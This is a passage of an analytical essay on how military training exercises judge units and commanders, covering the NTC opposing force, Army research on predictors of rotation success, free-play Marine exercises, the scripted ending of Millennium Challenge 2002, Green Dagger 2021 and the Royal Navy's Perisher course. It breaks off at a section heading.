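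Rosenberger's explanation began with permanent teams. The regiment's tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery lived, trained and fought together all the time, while a visiting brigade was often a temporary collection of units from different bases. He compared the matchup to a neighborhood pick-up team playing the Denver Broncos. People who know each other's voices on the radio lose less time working out who will do what, and they know whom they can trust.

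Rosenberger argued that people forget complex tasks quickly and that constant turnover reduces a unit's skill, so its proficiency depends on how often it trains. The regiment used only three basic manuals and drilled a small number of tasks until soldiers met the standard. Its cheapest and most influential exercise was walking the ground to learn how to use it.

Rosenberger considered certification the "most influential and discriminating difference". Nobody fought with the regiment until they had proved they could do their job. Soldiers and leaders at every level took written and oral examinations, served apprenticeships and gave practical demonstrations. The chief of staff had to show that he could run a wargame of a plan, and the regimental commander had to show that he could read terrain and picture the coming battle. Rosenberger complained that the rest of the Army did not require brigade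 and battalion commanders to demonstrate tactical mastery before they took command.

Rosenberger wrote in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 2* that the regiment could fight only as well as its commander could see the terrain, the enemy, himself and the battle to come. In *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 3*, he added that the regiment spent most of its time preparing instead of planning. After the commander issued an order, his subordinates took a ten-minute break and then returned to explain to him what he expected of each of them.

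Readers of the republished essay offered simpler explanations. They said the regiment knows the ground, it usually defends against visitors whose objectives it knows in advance and who tend to attack in familiar ways, and its soldiers can go home to showers and beds. Rosenberger had already rejected the idea that terrain and frequent practice fully explained the regiment's success, but practice has a large role in his own account. The regiment fought a new brigade each month, so if a brigade came back every 18 months, the regiment fought about 18 rotations for each one the brigade fought.

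One of these readers also pointed out that the Army had since reorganized its brigades as permanent combined-arms teams, much as Rosenberger wanted, and that the regiment still regularly beat them. This suggests that team organization alone doesn't explain the regiment's success. It is still unclear how much practice, certification and familiarity each contribute, because the regiment has all three and visitors have none. Moving the regiment would help to separate them. A reader proposed sending it to the Louisiana center to fight visiting brigades there, where it would keep its teams and its examinations but couldn't rely on its knowledge of the desert. Another suggested that Marines play the enemy for the Army and the Army for the Marines. Until someone runs a trial like this, the regiment's record is good evidence that it is a strong opponent, but weak evidence about which of its habits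 other units should copy.

### What mission results can measure

Most visiting units lose, so researchers working for the Army Research Institute, which studies soldiers and training, looked for what distinguished the units that did better. Keesling and Ford (2002), in *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance*, studied seven brigades that visited the National Training Center in fiscal years 1989 and 1990. They finished the work in 1994, and the institute later published it with a notice that the work might not meet the institute's scientific standards.

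Each brigade had two battalion task forces, which together could succeed in up to 12 missions against the opposing force. Observers rated each mission a success or a failure. The number of successes per brigade ranged from zero to five. Keesling and Ford compared these totals with 23 measures of the brigades and their training at home, including mileage, missing equipment, soldiers' test scores and ratings of leaders.

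They gave mileage a head start because an earlier study of other units had also linked it to results. They then searched for another measure that would improve the prediction and found officer stability, the percentage of officers who had been in the line companies, the ones that do the direct fighting, for at least four months. No further measure passed their test for inclusion. The resulting equation was

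successes = −15.07 + 0.006163 × miles per vehicle + 0.1642 × officer stability

where the miles are those driven in the six months before the rotation. For a brigade with 400 miles per vehicle and 90 percent officer stability, the equation predicts about 2.2 successes. Raising stability to 100 percent adds 1.6, as much as another 266 miles of driving. The R-squared, the share of the variation in results that the equation reproduces, was .912.

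This figure came from fitting seven brigades after a search for predictors. If the 22 measures other than mileage had been columns of random numbers, each would have had a 5 percent chance of passing the test for inclusion, so at least one would have passed about two times in three. At least one would have pushed R-squared to .912 or higher about 15 percent of the time. The real measures overlap, so there were fewer than 22 independent tries and the chance of a false find was somewhat lower. Even so, the fit is much weaker evidence than it would be if Keesling and Ford had named both predictors in advance.

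Keesling and Ford checked their result with a standard adjustment, which reduced R-squared to .87, and by resampling the seven brigades 100 times, which gave a range of .848 to .976. But the adjustment accounts for only the two predictors in the equation, not the other measures they tried, and the resampling, as they describe it, did not repeat the search for predictors. In the same data, officers' complaints about missing equipment correlated −.93 with success, which amounts to an R-squared of .86 from a single survey question. With only seven cases, an explanation that started with equipment instead of mileage could have fit nearly as well. Keesling and Ford also used their equation to estimate that a brigade with 70 percent stability would need 1,700 miles to reach seven successes, although no brigade in the study had driven more than 758 miles or succeeded more than five times.

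The measure closest to strategic competence was the staffs' rating of how well their task force commanders made decisions, which correlated −.15 with success. With only seven brigades, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.8 to .7, so it does not show whether good decisions made a difference. Staff officers gave these ratings before the rotation, when they had seen the commander run a headquarters at home more often than they had seen him fight.

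*The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (Peterson, 2008) later found no strong or widespread relationship between the stability of battalions' leadership and their training proficiency scores from the National Training Center. In 2003 the Army had begun moving toward keeping people together in their units for longer, on the theory that this would build cohesion and so make units more effective.

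Both results can be right because they concern different people. Keesling and Ford counted officers in the line companies, while Peterson looked at the group that commands the battalion. A battalion can keep its commander and senior staff for a year while its platoon leaders change. Limited evidence suggests that continuity matters more at lower levels. In *Relationship of Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance*, O'Mara (1989) found that, among 31 platoons, those whose leaders had been in their positions longer did better at the center. In *Light Infantry Performance at the Combat Training Centers*, Dyer, Fober and colleagues (1992) also linked leaders' experience and continuity to higher ratings for rifle platoons. However, O'Mara's platoons all came from one brigade, and Dyer and colleagues had complete data for only two of their six battalions when unexpected deployments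 ended the project.

### Observers as raters

Nearly all of this research depends on observers' opinions. O'Mara wanted to check whether observers agreed with one another, but each platoon had only one, so he compared the observer's ratings with those of the platoon's company commander. Across the 13 platoons for which he had both, the ratings of performance on missions correlated at .48. For the rotation as a whole, the correlation was .26, which could easily be chance. Company commanders also gave their platoons higher marks overall than the observers did.

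A correlation of .48 is respectable for two raters who watched from different places and had different stakes in the ratings. If it is a fair estimate of one rater's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about .65 for the average of two. Adding observers would therefore improve the ratings, but each one takes an experienced soldier away from another job.

Averaging ratings does not correct a mistaken impression that the raters share. *Relationships of Leadership Competence With Leader and Unit Performance Effectiveness* (Tremble, 1992) combined two projects in which observers and platoon members rated leaders on qualities such as planning, communication and supervision. Platoons whose leaders scored well tended to accomplish their missions. But the ratings of the separate qualities were also correlated with each other, as were the ratings of a platoon's two leaders, the lieutenant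 in command and the senior sergeant. Good leaders may be good at several things, and good lieutenants may bring out the best in their sergeants. But it is just as likely that observers who saw a platoon succeed thought well of its leaders and rated them highly on everything. In that case, a high rating for planning partly reflects the platoon's success, and the correlation between the two is weak evidence that planning contributed to it. Tremble called for methods that could distinguish the qualities from one another and one leader from the other.

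Findings also differ on whether leadership at home station predicts performance in desert training. O'Mara found no relationship, while Tremble found a consistent one. In Tremble's study, platoon members rated their leaders beforehand and also supplied some of the performance ratings, so soldiers who liked their lieutenant may have rated both generously. A promotion board would need to know whether the relationship holds when different people judge the leader and the battle.

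### Shots, hits and tracks on a map

Instrument records should be less subjective than observers' judgments, but they also need interpretation. In *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, Cady (2018) used the center's data to calculate how often weapons hit, how fast they fired, how widely units spread out and how quickly units moved. He wanted better inputs for the simulations the military uses when it buys weapons. Calculating how often a tank hits requires knowing which shot caused which hit, and Cady needed two rounds of matching, each with its own assumptions, to pair them.

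The center's hit codes don't always distinguish enemy fire from friendly fire. When a vehicle is hit, its display gives a code for the kind of weapon that struck it, and some codes cover weapons on both sides. One code stands for the American TOW antitank missile and two Soviet-designed missiles. Another stands for the cannon on the American Bradley fighting vehicle and the guns of the Soviet-designed ZSU 23-4. Matching hits to shots by time is harder when several tanks fire within a few seconds, and an error can give one crew credit for another's kill.

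Cady then ran a combat simulation 300 times, some with its standard inputs and some with inputs from the center. The source of the inputs had a highly significant effect on every outcome he examined, including how many vehicles each side lost. Crews in the desert evidently behaved differently from the simulation's standard crews. But their behavior was not necessarily closer to that of crews in combat, since they knew that no one was firing real shells at them.

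Position data can describe a battle without data on shots fired. In *Analysis of Organizational Performance at the US Army National Training Center* (2020), Werner, Leone and two colleagues at North Carolina State University used GPS tracks to measure doctrinal ideas such as mass, the concentration of forces. Changes in mass closely followed the timeline of the unit's operations. When they presented the work, they had not yet added a measure of the unit's overall performance, so the tracks could show when a commander concentrated his forces but not whether that was the right decision.

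Results based on kills also tend to reward execution more than judgment. Hallmark and Crowley (1997), in *Company Performance at the National Training Center*, found that companies planned better than they executed and moved better than they controlled their fire, though they could handle only basic planning, not complex planning. If a company with a sound plan shoots badly, the laser record will make its captain look like a poor thinker. An assessor can learn more about the captain's judgment from the after-action review discussion than from the kill count, because there the captain has to explain what he expected the enemy to do.

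### Two brigades rarely face the same enemy

In 1999 GAO found that the opposing force did not fight every unit equally hard, which made units' results harder to compare. Until March 1998 the Army required units to train as whole battalions at home and earn a certificate before going to the National Training Center. It dropped the rule because personnel shortages and the pace of deployments had made it impossible for many units to follow. Of the 96 battalion commanders who answered GAO's survey, 47 percent said their unit had been only somewhat or marginally ready for battalion-level tasks when it arrived.

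The three centers responded by restraining the opposing force. They limited its use of mines and chemical weapons, and its commander needed permission to exceed his artillery allowance. Its scouts could destroy only a certain number of the visitors' vehicles with artillery at night, so that the visitors could still start their mission in the morning. Some easing was sensible, because a unit that loses most of its tanks before an attack cannot practice the attack. But an Army official told GAO that many commanders went home with too high an opinion of themselves and their units.

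Easing conditions also shrinks the differences that an assessor is looking for. Two commanders might lose the same number of vehicles, one against an enemy at full strength and the other against an enemy with half its mines and shells. An analyst could correct for this if the centers kept good records of how much they had eased each battle. GAO found that the Army had collected large amounts of data but had never standardized how it did so. As a result, the Army could not combine the data to find trends and didn't know how much the exercises improved units and leaders.

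According to Modern War Institute's *Preparing Your Unit to Win the First Fight of the Next War*, the center has since been adapting its opposing force to early lessons from the war in Ukraine, where sensors make it hard to hide and precision weapons strike in large numbers. In front of its main defense, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment now sets up a belt three to five kilometers deep in which scouts and antitank crews do most of the fighting. Drones and other unmanned systems watch another five to ten kilometers beyond the belt. A cell at regimental headquarters combines their reports and directs artillery, jamming and cyberattacks.

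In an article for the Modern War Institute, the regiment's officers explained why using drones and jammers was hard for them too. The regiment has only about 40 percent of an armored brigade's combat power, and for decades it had won with simple, flexible plans. Each new drone and jammer required more coordination, which made the plans harder to keep simple. Jamming in the wrong place can also block friendly communications. The officers had headquarters choose the targets and let leaders near the front decide where to position the equipment. This was in effect a small experiment in strategic adaptation, though nobody scores the opposing force on it.

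These changes also shift more of the scoring from lasers to people. The center's drones carry no laser sensors, so when a visiting soldier shoots at one, an observer radios the details to an air defense officer at the exercise's division headquarters, who declares a hit or a miss. The National Training Center publishes a table of ranges and odds for this procedure. In the table, a Stinger missile has an 80 percent chance of a kill and a Coyote interceptor 90 percent, while soldiers with rifles and machine guns need 100 to 200 rounds to bring down a small drone. Electronic warfare against the drone's controls works 100 percent of the time within its range. If real drones resist jamming, the exercise will overrate a brigade that relied on its jammers.

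### Do the results predict combat?

The Army Research Institute's studies treat performance at the centers as the outcome to explain. O'Mara called it "a credible criterion of unit performance", and Dyer and colleagues used it to measure combat readiness. The studies can suggest how to do well at the centers, but they assume that units that do well there will also do well in war.

Navy fighter crews did much better over North Vietnam after Topgun opened, and supporters of this kind of training can cite that as evidence. If each result is independent, chance alone would produce an improvement that large about once in 800 tries. But the crews also had a better missile by then, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

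Even if the school deserves most of the credit, its record is evidence only that realistic practice improved the pilots as a group. To select pilots by their results at the school, the Navy would need to know whether those who did best there also did best over Vietnam, because a school can improve everyone without ranking them correctly.

The 1991 war against Iraq does not show whether the National Training Center judged individual commanders soundly. The center had existed for a decade by then, and the war was also fought in a desert, against an army with much of the Soviet equipment that the opposing force imitated. But American ground units won so consistently that the results can't be used to distinguish brigades that had done well at the center from those that had done badly. Training may have contributed a great deal to these victories, but its share is hard to isolate because weeks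 of bombing had weakened the Iraqi army and American tank crews could see and shoot farther than Iraqi ones.

A proper test would rank brigades by their last rotation before a war and have people who did not know the ranking rate their wartime performance. It would need standardized records and brigades that had changed little between the rotation and the war. At the 40 percent yearly turnover that Rosenberger described, fewer than half of the soldiers who fought in one rotation would still be in the brigade 18 months later if departures were random. A commander's own record is easier to follow because it moves with him, but he may fight the war with a different brigade.

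In 1999 the commanding general of the National Training Center told GAO that potential opponents had learned from the 1991 Gulf War not to fight American forces on open ground, and that he expected future conflicts to move into cities. At the time, his center offered no urban combat and used civilians mostly at a single roadblock. The Louisiana center, which had trained light infantry and special operations forces for messier conflicts, offered both urban combat and civilians. By 2025 the National Training Center's rulebook covered urban operations, trench fighting, civilians and cyberattacks.

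## Free-play exercises and the problem of judging them

Visiting commanders at the National Training Center write their own plans, but the staff can hold back the enemy's artillery or return a destroyed column to the fight. In full free play nobody scripts the outcome, which also leads to the worst arguments about who won and why.

### Live fire and free play in the same desert

The Marine Corps trains both ways at Twentynine Palms, its large base in California's Mojave Desert. Captain Michael Hanson, who taught infantry there from 2017 to 2020, described the training in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021). In the traditional live-fire events, instructors known as Coyotes operate the targets and decide the effect of each shot. They make a unit combine mortars, artillery, airplanes and helicopters before its infantry closes on an objective, even when one of these would be enough. Marines complained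 about the "Titanium BMP", a target representing an enemy armored vehicle that survived repeated air attacks until the infantry arrived and destroyed it.

The rule ensures that every unit practices the hardest version of the task, but the targets are hulks that stay put while a unit takes up to half an hour to adjust its fire. Marines who dig in at the end know that nobody will attack them, so they don't bother to hide their positions. A commander can make technical mistakes in these events, but no opponent can deceive him or defeat his plan with a better one.

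In spring 2018 the Corps tried a battle with blank ammunition, in which two visiting battalions faced a third that played the enemy. Commanders kept every Marine on guard throughout the first day against attacks that never came, and then had to fight on with exhausted troops. Friendly units attacked toward each other without coordinating and hit their own side. In one of the larger battles of 2019, a battalion commander learned from airborne cameras that the defenders of a mock city were gathered in the district he planned to enter. He switched his attack to the industrial district and took them completely by surprise. In another, British Royal Marines kept the Americans from finding all their howitzers by hiding them with the barrels pushed into the windows of buildings, wheeling them out only to fire, and setting up dummy guns made from hardware-store supplies.

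Free play also has drawbacks. The two sides cannot fire live ammunition at each other, so Marines lose the chance to practice moving close behind real shells, which few other bases allow. A unit is not guaranteed to practice a particular task, such as fighting in a city, because artillery may destroy it on the way there. If one side collapses on the first day, the controllers can either send home the thousands of people who traveled to the desert or restore the losing side's strength, as observers do at the National Training Center.

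In a handbook on free play in the Marine Corps Gazette (2020), Lieutenant Garrett Boyce argues that commanders are too quick to rescue the losing side, and that a squad leader who loses his whole squad in an exercise learns as much as one who does everything right. This is persuasive for a squad, which can try again the same day, but harder to apply to a division that has crossed the country for one mock battle.

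### Six days, two forces and their umpires

After the 2018 trial, General Robert Neller, the head of the Marine Corps, ordered that the regular training cycle end with a free-play battle starting in the fall of 2019. This became the MAGTF Warfighting Exercise. A MAGTF, or Marine air-ground task force, puts infantry, aircraft and supply units under one commander. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactical Training and Exercise Control Group*, the official page of the Coyotes' unit, describes the exercise as a six-day battle between two such forces. The Coyotes run and umpire it and decide the results of simulated attacks.

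*Marines from around the Corps take part in MWX 2-23* (Bray, 2023) describes the 2023 exercise, in which two regiment-sized forces fought for control of more than 761,600 acres, or about 1,190 square miles, and role-players acted as civilians in the mock city.

The two sides start on unequal terms by design. Before the 2019 exercise, planners explained in the 2nd Marine Division's *“Peer/Near-Peer” Fight Looms* (2019) that their opponent would be smaller but would have newer technology, including portable GPS jammers and swarms of small drones. The opponent's core was the 7th Marine Regiment, which is based at Twentynine Palms and knows the terrain. The division's commander said he had chosen this handicap deliberately. Preparation also differs in the current program, where the visiting force does 31 days of live-fire training, while infantry battalions that will play the adversary spend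 45 days in an exercise centered on urban combat against a live opponent.

The control group also has its own professional opposing force, and it invites companies to lend that force new equipment to try out during exercises. A visiting commander may therefore face a drone that the previous year's visitors did not.

### From a claimed strike to a ruling

Boyce's handbook shows adjudication at its simplest. He wrote it for squads and platoons without laser equipment and adapted its vocabulary from the Coyotes. A controller walks with each fire team, usually four Marines, and tells them which of four grades of fire they are under.

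| Grade | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| No fire | Move and shoot freely |
| Sporadic fire | Move and shoot, while using cover |
| Effective fire | Move only if the team or a neighbor fires back hard enough |
| Heavy effective fire | Stay put until another unit suppresses the enemy |

Suppose a red fire team at the edge of a town spots a blue team crossing open ground.

1. Red's controller radios Blue's controller. He gives both positions, names the weapons his team is about to use, and recommends at least one casualty because the blue team has no cover.
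2. Blue's controller makes the ruling. In Boyce's example, he agrees to one death and heavy effective fire.
3. The red Marines "fire" by shouting out their shots.
4. Blue's controller tells his team that it is pinned down and names the dead Marine, who lies down.
5. Red's controller tells his team what they see, including the man falling and a few stray shots coming back.
6. If the controllers disagree, or their radio traffic becomes too confused to follow, a lead controller settles the matter and announces the current losses of both sides.

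The two controllers agreed on the result before anyone fired. Red's choice of position and Blue's decision to cross in the open influenced it, but marksmanship did not. If Blue's controller had noticed a dip in the ground and ruled the fire sporadic, the squad leader's decision would have been the same, but the team would have kept moving and might have entered the town.

Good rulings also take many controllers. Boyce wants one for every fire team, so a battle between two platoons needs 18, each with a radio. He recalls battles at Twentynine Palms with too few controllers to assign casualties accurately. He also recalls platoon exercises in which the leader nearly always declared the larger squad the winner, even when the smaller one had fought more creatively. He warns controllers not to accuse a unit of cheating just for trying something unusual. Such accusations penalize the originality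 that free play is supposed to test.

In large exercises, computers do much of the judging, so the rulings depend on the model's assumptions. Suppose one side fires 60 missiles at a fleet, and two hits put a ship out of action. If the model assumes the fleet's defenses stop 80 percent of the missiles, 12 get through and can disable six ships. At 90 percent, six get through and can disable three. The same attack plan can disable only half as many ships because someone entered a higher interception rate.

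Sometimes an assumption decides the outcome of an exercise. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts an example from 2001, when the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy in an exercise called Unified Vision. He had 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. The controllers told him that the American side had destroyed all of them, although its commander never knew where they were, because the controllers assumed that future sensors would find the missiles. The organizers, U.S. Joint Forces Command, then told Congress that the exercise supported their ideas about future warfare. Van Riper complained, and they promised him an honest, free-play exercise the following year.

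### Millennium Challenge 2002

U.S. Joint Forces Command called the next event the largest joint experiment the United States had ever run. More than 13,500 service members took part from 25 locations in July and August 2002, at a cost that Zenko puts at $250 million. The exercise was set in 2007 and was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with superior information and precise strikes. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a Blue team of 350 people playing the United States. Van Riper led a Red team of 90 people playing a Persian Gulf country that resembled Iraq or Iran. Before the exercise began, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters that it was free play and the enemy could win.

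Van Riper explained his thinking in a secret report to the command, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released it in part in 2024, and it is available from the National Security Archive. Blue had massed ships inside the Gulf and issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. Red had tried twice to open talks and received no answer. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, and decided to strike first.

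He kept his plans off the radio because he expected Blue to intercept it. Couriers took the most sensitive messages, and control towers signaled to aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July he let about two thirds of the planned aircraft rehearse over land, and saw no reaction from Blue. But a Blue intelligence summary from mid-July had described Red training for a near-simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship.

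The attack came from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. According to Zenko, it overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and, in ten minutes at most, sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Bell later said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy".

The official result was much smaller. Van Riper reported that the control group counted only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He wrote that it arrived at this number by working out the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". (JTF is a joint task force, here Bell's command.) A retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships had separately assessed the damage. Someone then found that a flaw in the simulation had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting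 down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer threw out every hit from the air-launched missiles and concluded that Blue would have saved just one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

Kernan had a practical reason for refloating the rest. Real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to carry out landings, which required a fleet, and Zenko reports that they had a window of only 36 hours. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing that September, Kernan said that the services needed some of the equipment for operations elsewhere and could spare it only briefly. He also distinguished an exercise, in which troops practice existing methods, from an experiment, in which the command tests a concept. He said that Red was free to think in both but was not "unconstrained" in either.

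The command also questioned whether the attack was realistic. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that an adjudicator ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. Kernan argued that a real fleet would not have sailed so close to shore, according to the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006).

That objection has some merit, and Van Riper's own report supports part of it. The fleet was an easy target in the Gulf on the opening day partly because the scenario jumped forward in time and put it there. But the jump also hurt Red, which had planned to lay mines and attack the ships on their way in. Neither side could say what would have happened without the jump.

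How the command recorded the battle should have depended on why it refloated the ships. If it did so to keep the landing on schedule, it could have recorded 19 sunken ships as the result of the first battle and started a second. If it did so because it thought the sinkings were unrealistic, it needed to explain how the fleet would have survived. Instead, it counted four losses because Blue needed the other ships.

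Red then worked under a growing list of restrictions. Van Riper recorded the reasons the control group gave him and rated how much each restriction would harm the assessment.

| What Red wanted to do | Reason for refusing | Van Riper's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ships on their way to the Gulf | Blue could not revise its plan of strikes during the time jump | Moderate |
| Shoot down an airliner chartered to carry Blue troops | The computer running the deployment schedule could not stop or change it | Moderate to significant |
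| Keep the general's ties to his government unclear | Blue's diplomatic players were too few and had other duties | Significant |
| Launch major attacks at night | Blue had too few staff to play around the clock | Significant |
| Use nerve gas if Blue landed | It did not fit the general's character; later, the reply would be too secret for the exercise | Significant |

Some of these reasons are mundane, which makes them believable. A computer with too little memory can prevent an airliner from being shot down in an exercise. The night rules also changed twice in two days. Zenko writes that neither side could attack at night, but messages that Van Riper copied into his report show that from 29 July Blue could start a fight at night and Red could not.

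On the same day, the exercise director began giving orders to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. The staff switched on Red's simulated air-defense radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and planned to switch off any that survived. When Van Riper protested, Kernan told him that the real enemy would never have acted as he did. Van Riper stepped down after six days and stayed on as an adviser. Later the control group had Red's garrisons on two of the four disputed islands surrender, because Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four. Blue also failed to find the Red general, so the control group scripted his location each day from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

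Kernan's deputy denied that anyone had "cooked" the books, but Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its final report, quoted by Zenko, that it had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. The command attributed Red's opening success largely to Blue's reliance on familiar American tactics. Its evidence therefore supports Van Riper's account of how the exercise ended. It gives less support to the popular conclusion that a few missiles and speedboats would have sunk a real carrier group, because the result in the exercise depended on an artificial starting position and a simulation with known faults.

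Both versions of the battle were poor tests of the concept, and Kernan did not claim that it had passed outright. By September he was putting forward only two of its four main ideas. He held back the two that depended most on understanding the enemy and predicting its reactions, saying they needed more work.

### Green Dagger 2021

When exercises have no official winner, newspapers and participants sometimes name one. In October 2021, British Royal Marines fought in the final battle of Green Dagger, an exercise at Twentynine Palms. The Royal Navy (2021) had announced the battle as a "free play battle" between British and Dutch marines and the US Marine Corps that would evaluate the effectiveness of the allied forces. Afterward, the *Telegraph* reported that the Royal Marines had destroyed most of an American unit, and that the Americans had asked for a reset halfway through and later surrendered.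 It also reported that the British had expanded their territory from under 20 percent of the exercise area to more than 65 percent.

The Marine Corps rejected the story. In Task & Purpose (2021), a military news site, a spokesman for the base said that winners "are never determined" and that the exercise gave nobody a chance to surrender, keep score or reset. He also confirmed that the Royal Marines had fought under the American 7th Marine Regiment against a force drawn from the 3rd Marine Regiment, so the force they were supposed to have humiliated had been fighting Americans as well as the British.

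The Royal Navy's own article, *Royal Marines complete Mojave Desert exercises with fiery five-day battle* (2021), fits parts of both versions. It reports that a force from five countries, including the United States, held over two thirds of the battlefield after repelling a last-minute assault. It does not mention a surrender or a reset.

The denial of a reset is narrower than it looks. *Marine Corps Rejects Reports That It ‘Surrendered’ To British Forces During Exercise* (Trevithick, 2021) includes a fuller statement, in which the base added that its staff adjust scenarios "as needed" to help commanders meet their training objectives. Trevithick notes that exercises do restore units, and he quotes a Marine veteran who had heard from contacts at the base that the allied side destroyed the American force, which then "regenerated". This account is hearsay, but it is compatible with the official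 statement if the staff restored the force without calling it a reset.

The territorial gain is the best-supported part of the story, because the *Telegraph* and the Royal Navy give similar figures and the Marine Corps disputed neither. Anyone judging the commanders would need to know how the controllers ruled on the fighting that produced the gain, but no published account explains this.

### From a winning side to a better commander

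Even an undisputed win at Green Dagger would have been hard to credit to one person. Lieutenant Colonel Andy Dow led 40 Commando, the core of the British contingent, but the whole allied force answered to the 7th Marine Regiment. That force defended urban areas on the regiment's home ground against opponents who had just finished a month of live-fire training. A promotion board would have to decide how much of the result to credit to Dow, how much to the regimental commander, and how much to the location and preparation.

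A single battle would tell the board little about which of two colonels is better. Suppose the better one wins 60 percent of their battles under equal conditions, and the board starts by giving each an even chance of being the better. If colonel A beats colonel B once, the chance that A is better rises to 60 percent. If umpires' rulings unrelated to either colonel decide half of all battles, and favor each side equally often, the chance rises only to 55 percent.

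New equipment makes a win even weaker evidence of skill, although it can make a loss more revealing. Suppose A has so many jammers and drones that A's side wins 85 percent of battles if A is the better colonel and 75 percent if B is. A win raises the chance that A is better from 50 percent to 53. A loss lowers it to about 38 percent, because the better colonel would seldom lose with such an advantage. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's equipment included weapons that the Pentagon did not plan to field until well after 2007. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more antimissile interceptors of one type than could have existed even on an accelerated schedule. Even without the scripting, a Blue victory would have been weak evidence of Bell's skill.

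Players also behave differently because they know that nobody will die. The simulated crews of Red's explosive speedboats attacked without hesitation, but an officer in a real war would have to find people willing to do this and keep the plan secret from those who were not. Everyone at Green Dagger knew which day the fighting would stop, so the commander of the last-minute assault could use up his reserves without worrying about the next morning. Exercises may therefore make bold commanders look better than they are. They may also make troops look more careless than they would be in war. Hanson saw Marines sitting upright on hilltops in full view of the enemy, and some of them would probably have lain down under real fire.

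Boyce advises controllers to evaluate the unit and to judge its leader only by whether he accomplishes the mission. This rule is workable for a platoon sergeant who trains squads every week and will see each leader many times with similar troops, but it is a bad rule for a board that has only one battle to judge by.

### What an opponent can find out

Neller defended free play in a letter to the Marine Corps, arguing that only an opposed exercise lets Marines practice against an enemy who can contest everything they do. Hanson's observations from three exercises in 2019 are the most concrete evidence for this. In one, artillery destroyed the same rifle company three times, and each time the company had parked its armored vehicles close together with its Marines inside or nearby. In another, enemy aircraft struck a battalion's forward headquarters first, which stood in the open with its vehicles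 clustered together. The umpires counted the battalion commander among the dead.

The exercise showed that the company kept parking its vehicles the same way even after losing everything. An inspector with a camera could have noticed the parked vehicles, but seeing the mistake repeated required an opponent who struck repeatedly and a commander who was free to make the same choice again. For a promotion board, this pattern is also better evidence than the final score, because the company made the same decision three times under similar conditions, and neither the umpires nor the equipment determined where it parked.

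Millennium Challenge offers a similar lesson about staffs. Blue's own intelligence summary contained a warning that a careful reader might have found, but until Red attacked, nobody could see that the warning had not changed what Blue did.

Exercises expose failures more easily than they correct them. Hanson reports that Marines improved visibly during each exercise and were spreading out and hiding their vehicles by the end. But the main lessons stayed largely the same from one exercise to the next, as new units arrived with the old habits. Hanson was an instructor in the program and wrote to promote its lessons, so his account is weak evidence of whether units kept the better habits after they went home.

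Bell's career is a reason not to judge a commander by a loss in free play. He called the sinking of his fleet a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson". Soon after the exercise, the Army promoted him to four-star general, and he joked that his superiors must have decided that anyone beaten so badly had learned something. By his own estimate, he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

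## Live tests that decide who may command

The Royal Navy's Submarine Command Course, which submariners call Perisher, is a rare case of a live, opposed test that decides an individual's career. A British naval officer who fails it will normally never serve in a submarine again, whereas General Bell was promoted soon after losing a fleet in an exercise. According to *Perisher*, Lang's review of a history of the course, it began in 1917 as five days of instruction in attacking with a periscope. It now lasts five months.

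### Five months, stage by stage

Four to six officers start each course, usually in their late twenties or early thirties. An experienced submarine captain with the title of Teacher examines them. The historian Peter Hennessy went to sea with the candidates in 2012 and 2013, and *The Franchise of the Deep* (2015), a chapter of a book on the British submarine service, describes both trips.

The first months take place ashore, in classrooms and simulators. According to the Royal Navy's *Would-be submarine commanders put to the test aboard HMS Artful* (2021), officers who are not good enough at this stage do not go to sea. The others spend the last few weeks aboard a nuclear submarine, taking turns as captain.

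In an exercise at sea called "eyes only", warships charge at the submarine while the candidate tracks them using only the periscope and a stopwatch. In 2012 a destroyer came in at 30 knots and turned away at 300 yards. The submarine needs about a minute to reach a safe depth, so the candidate has to estimate the ship's distance and work out how long he can keep looking. A frigate at 29 knots covers about 980 yards in a minute, so if one turns toward him at 1,500 yards, he has about half a minute before he must dive.

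The course then moves to shallow water off western Scotland. In April 2012 HMS Tireless had to photograph lighthouses and harbors there while two frigates, a minesweeper and helicopters hunted her. The candidates navigated without GPS, as they would in a war, but the submarine's permanent captain could see the true position and step in. When the hunters lost track of the boat, Teacher had the crew fire a white smoke grenade to reveal her position and keep the candidates under enough stress.

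On the last day of the October 2013 course, aboard HMS Triumph, the candidate in command dealt with a steam leak, a hostile submarine, a hydraulic burst, an electrical failure and a fire within 15 minutes. He still got the photographs he had been sent to take. By then the candidates had gone three and a half weeks without sleeping more than four hours at a stretch. Earlier that week, Teacher had secretly told a young sailor to lock himself in the radio room with a hostage, and one candidate spent an hour and a half talking him out.

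Teacher can remove a candidate at any point up to the last minutes. Forces News' *'Perisher'* reports that candidates have no appeal and no second attempt. An officer who fails leaves with a bottle of whisky and advice about a career elsewhere in the Navy. According to the Royal Navy (2022), one who passes becomes an executive officer, the second in command of a submarine, and only later competes for command of his own boat.

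### How many fail

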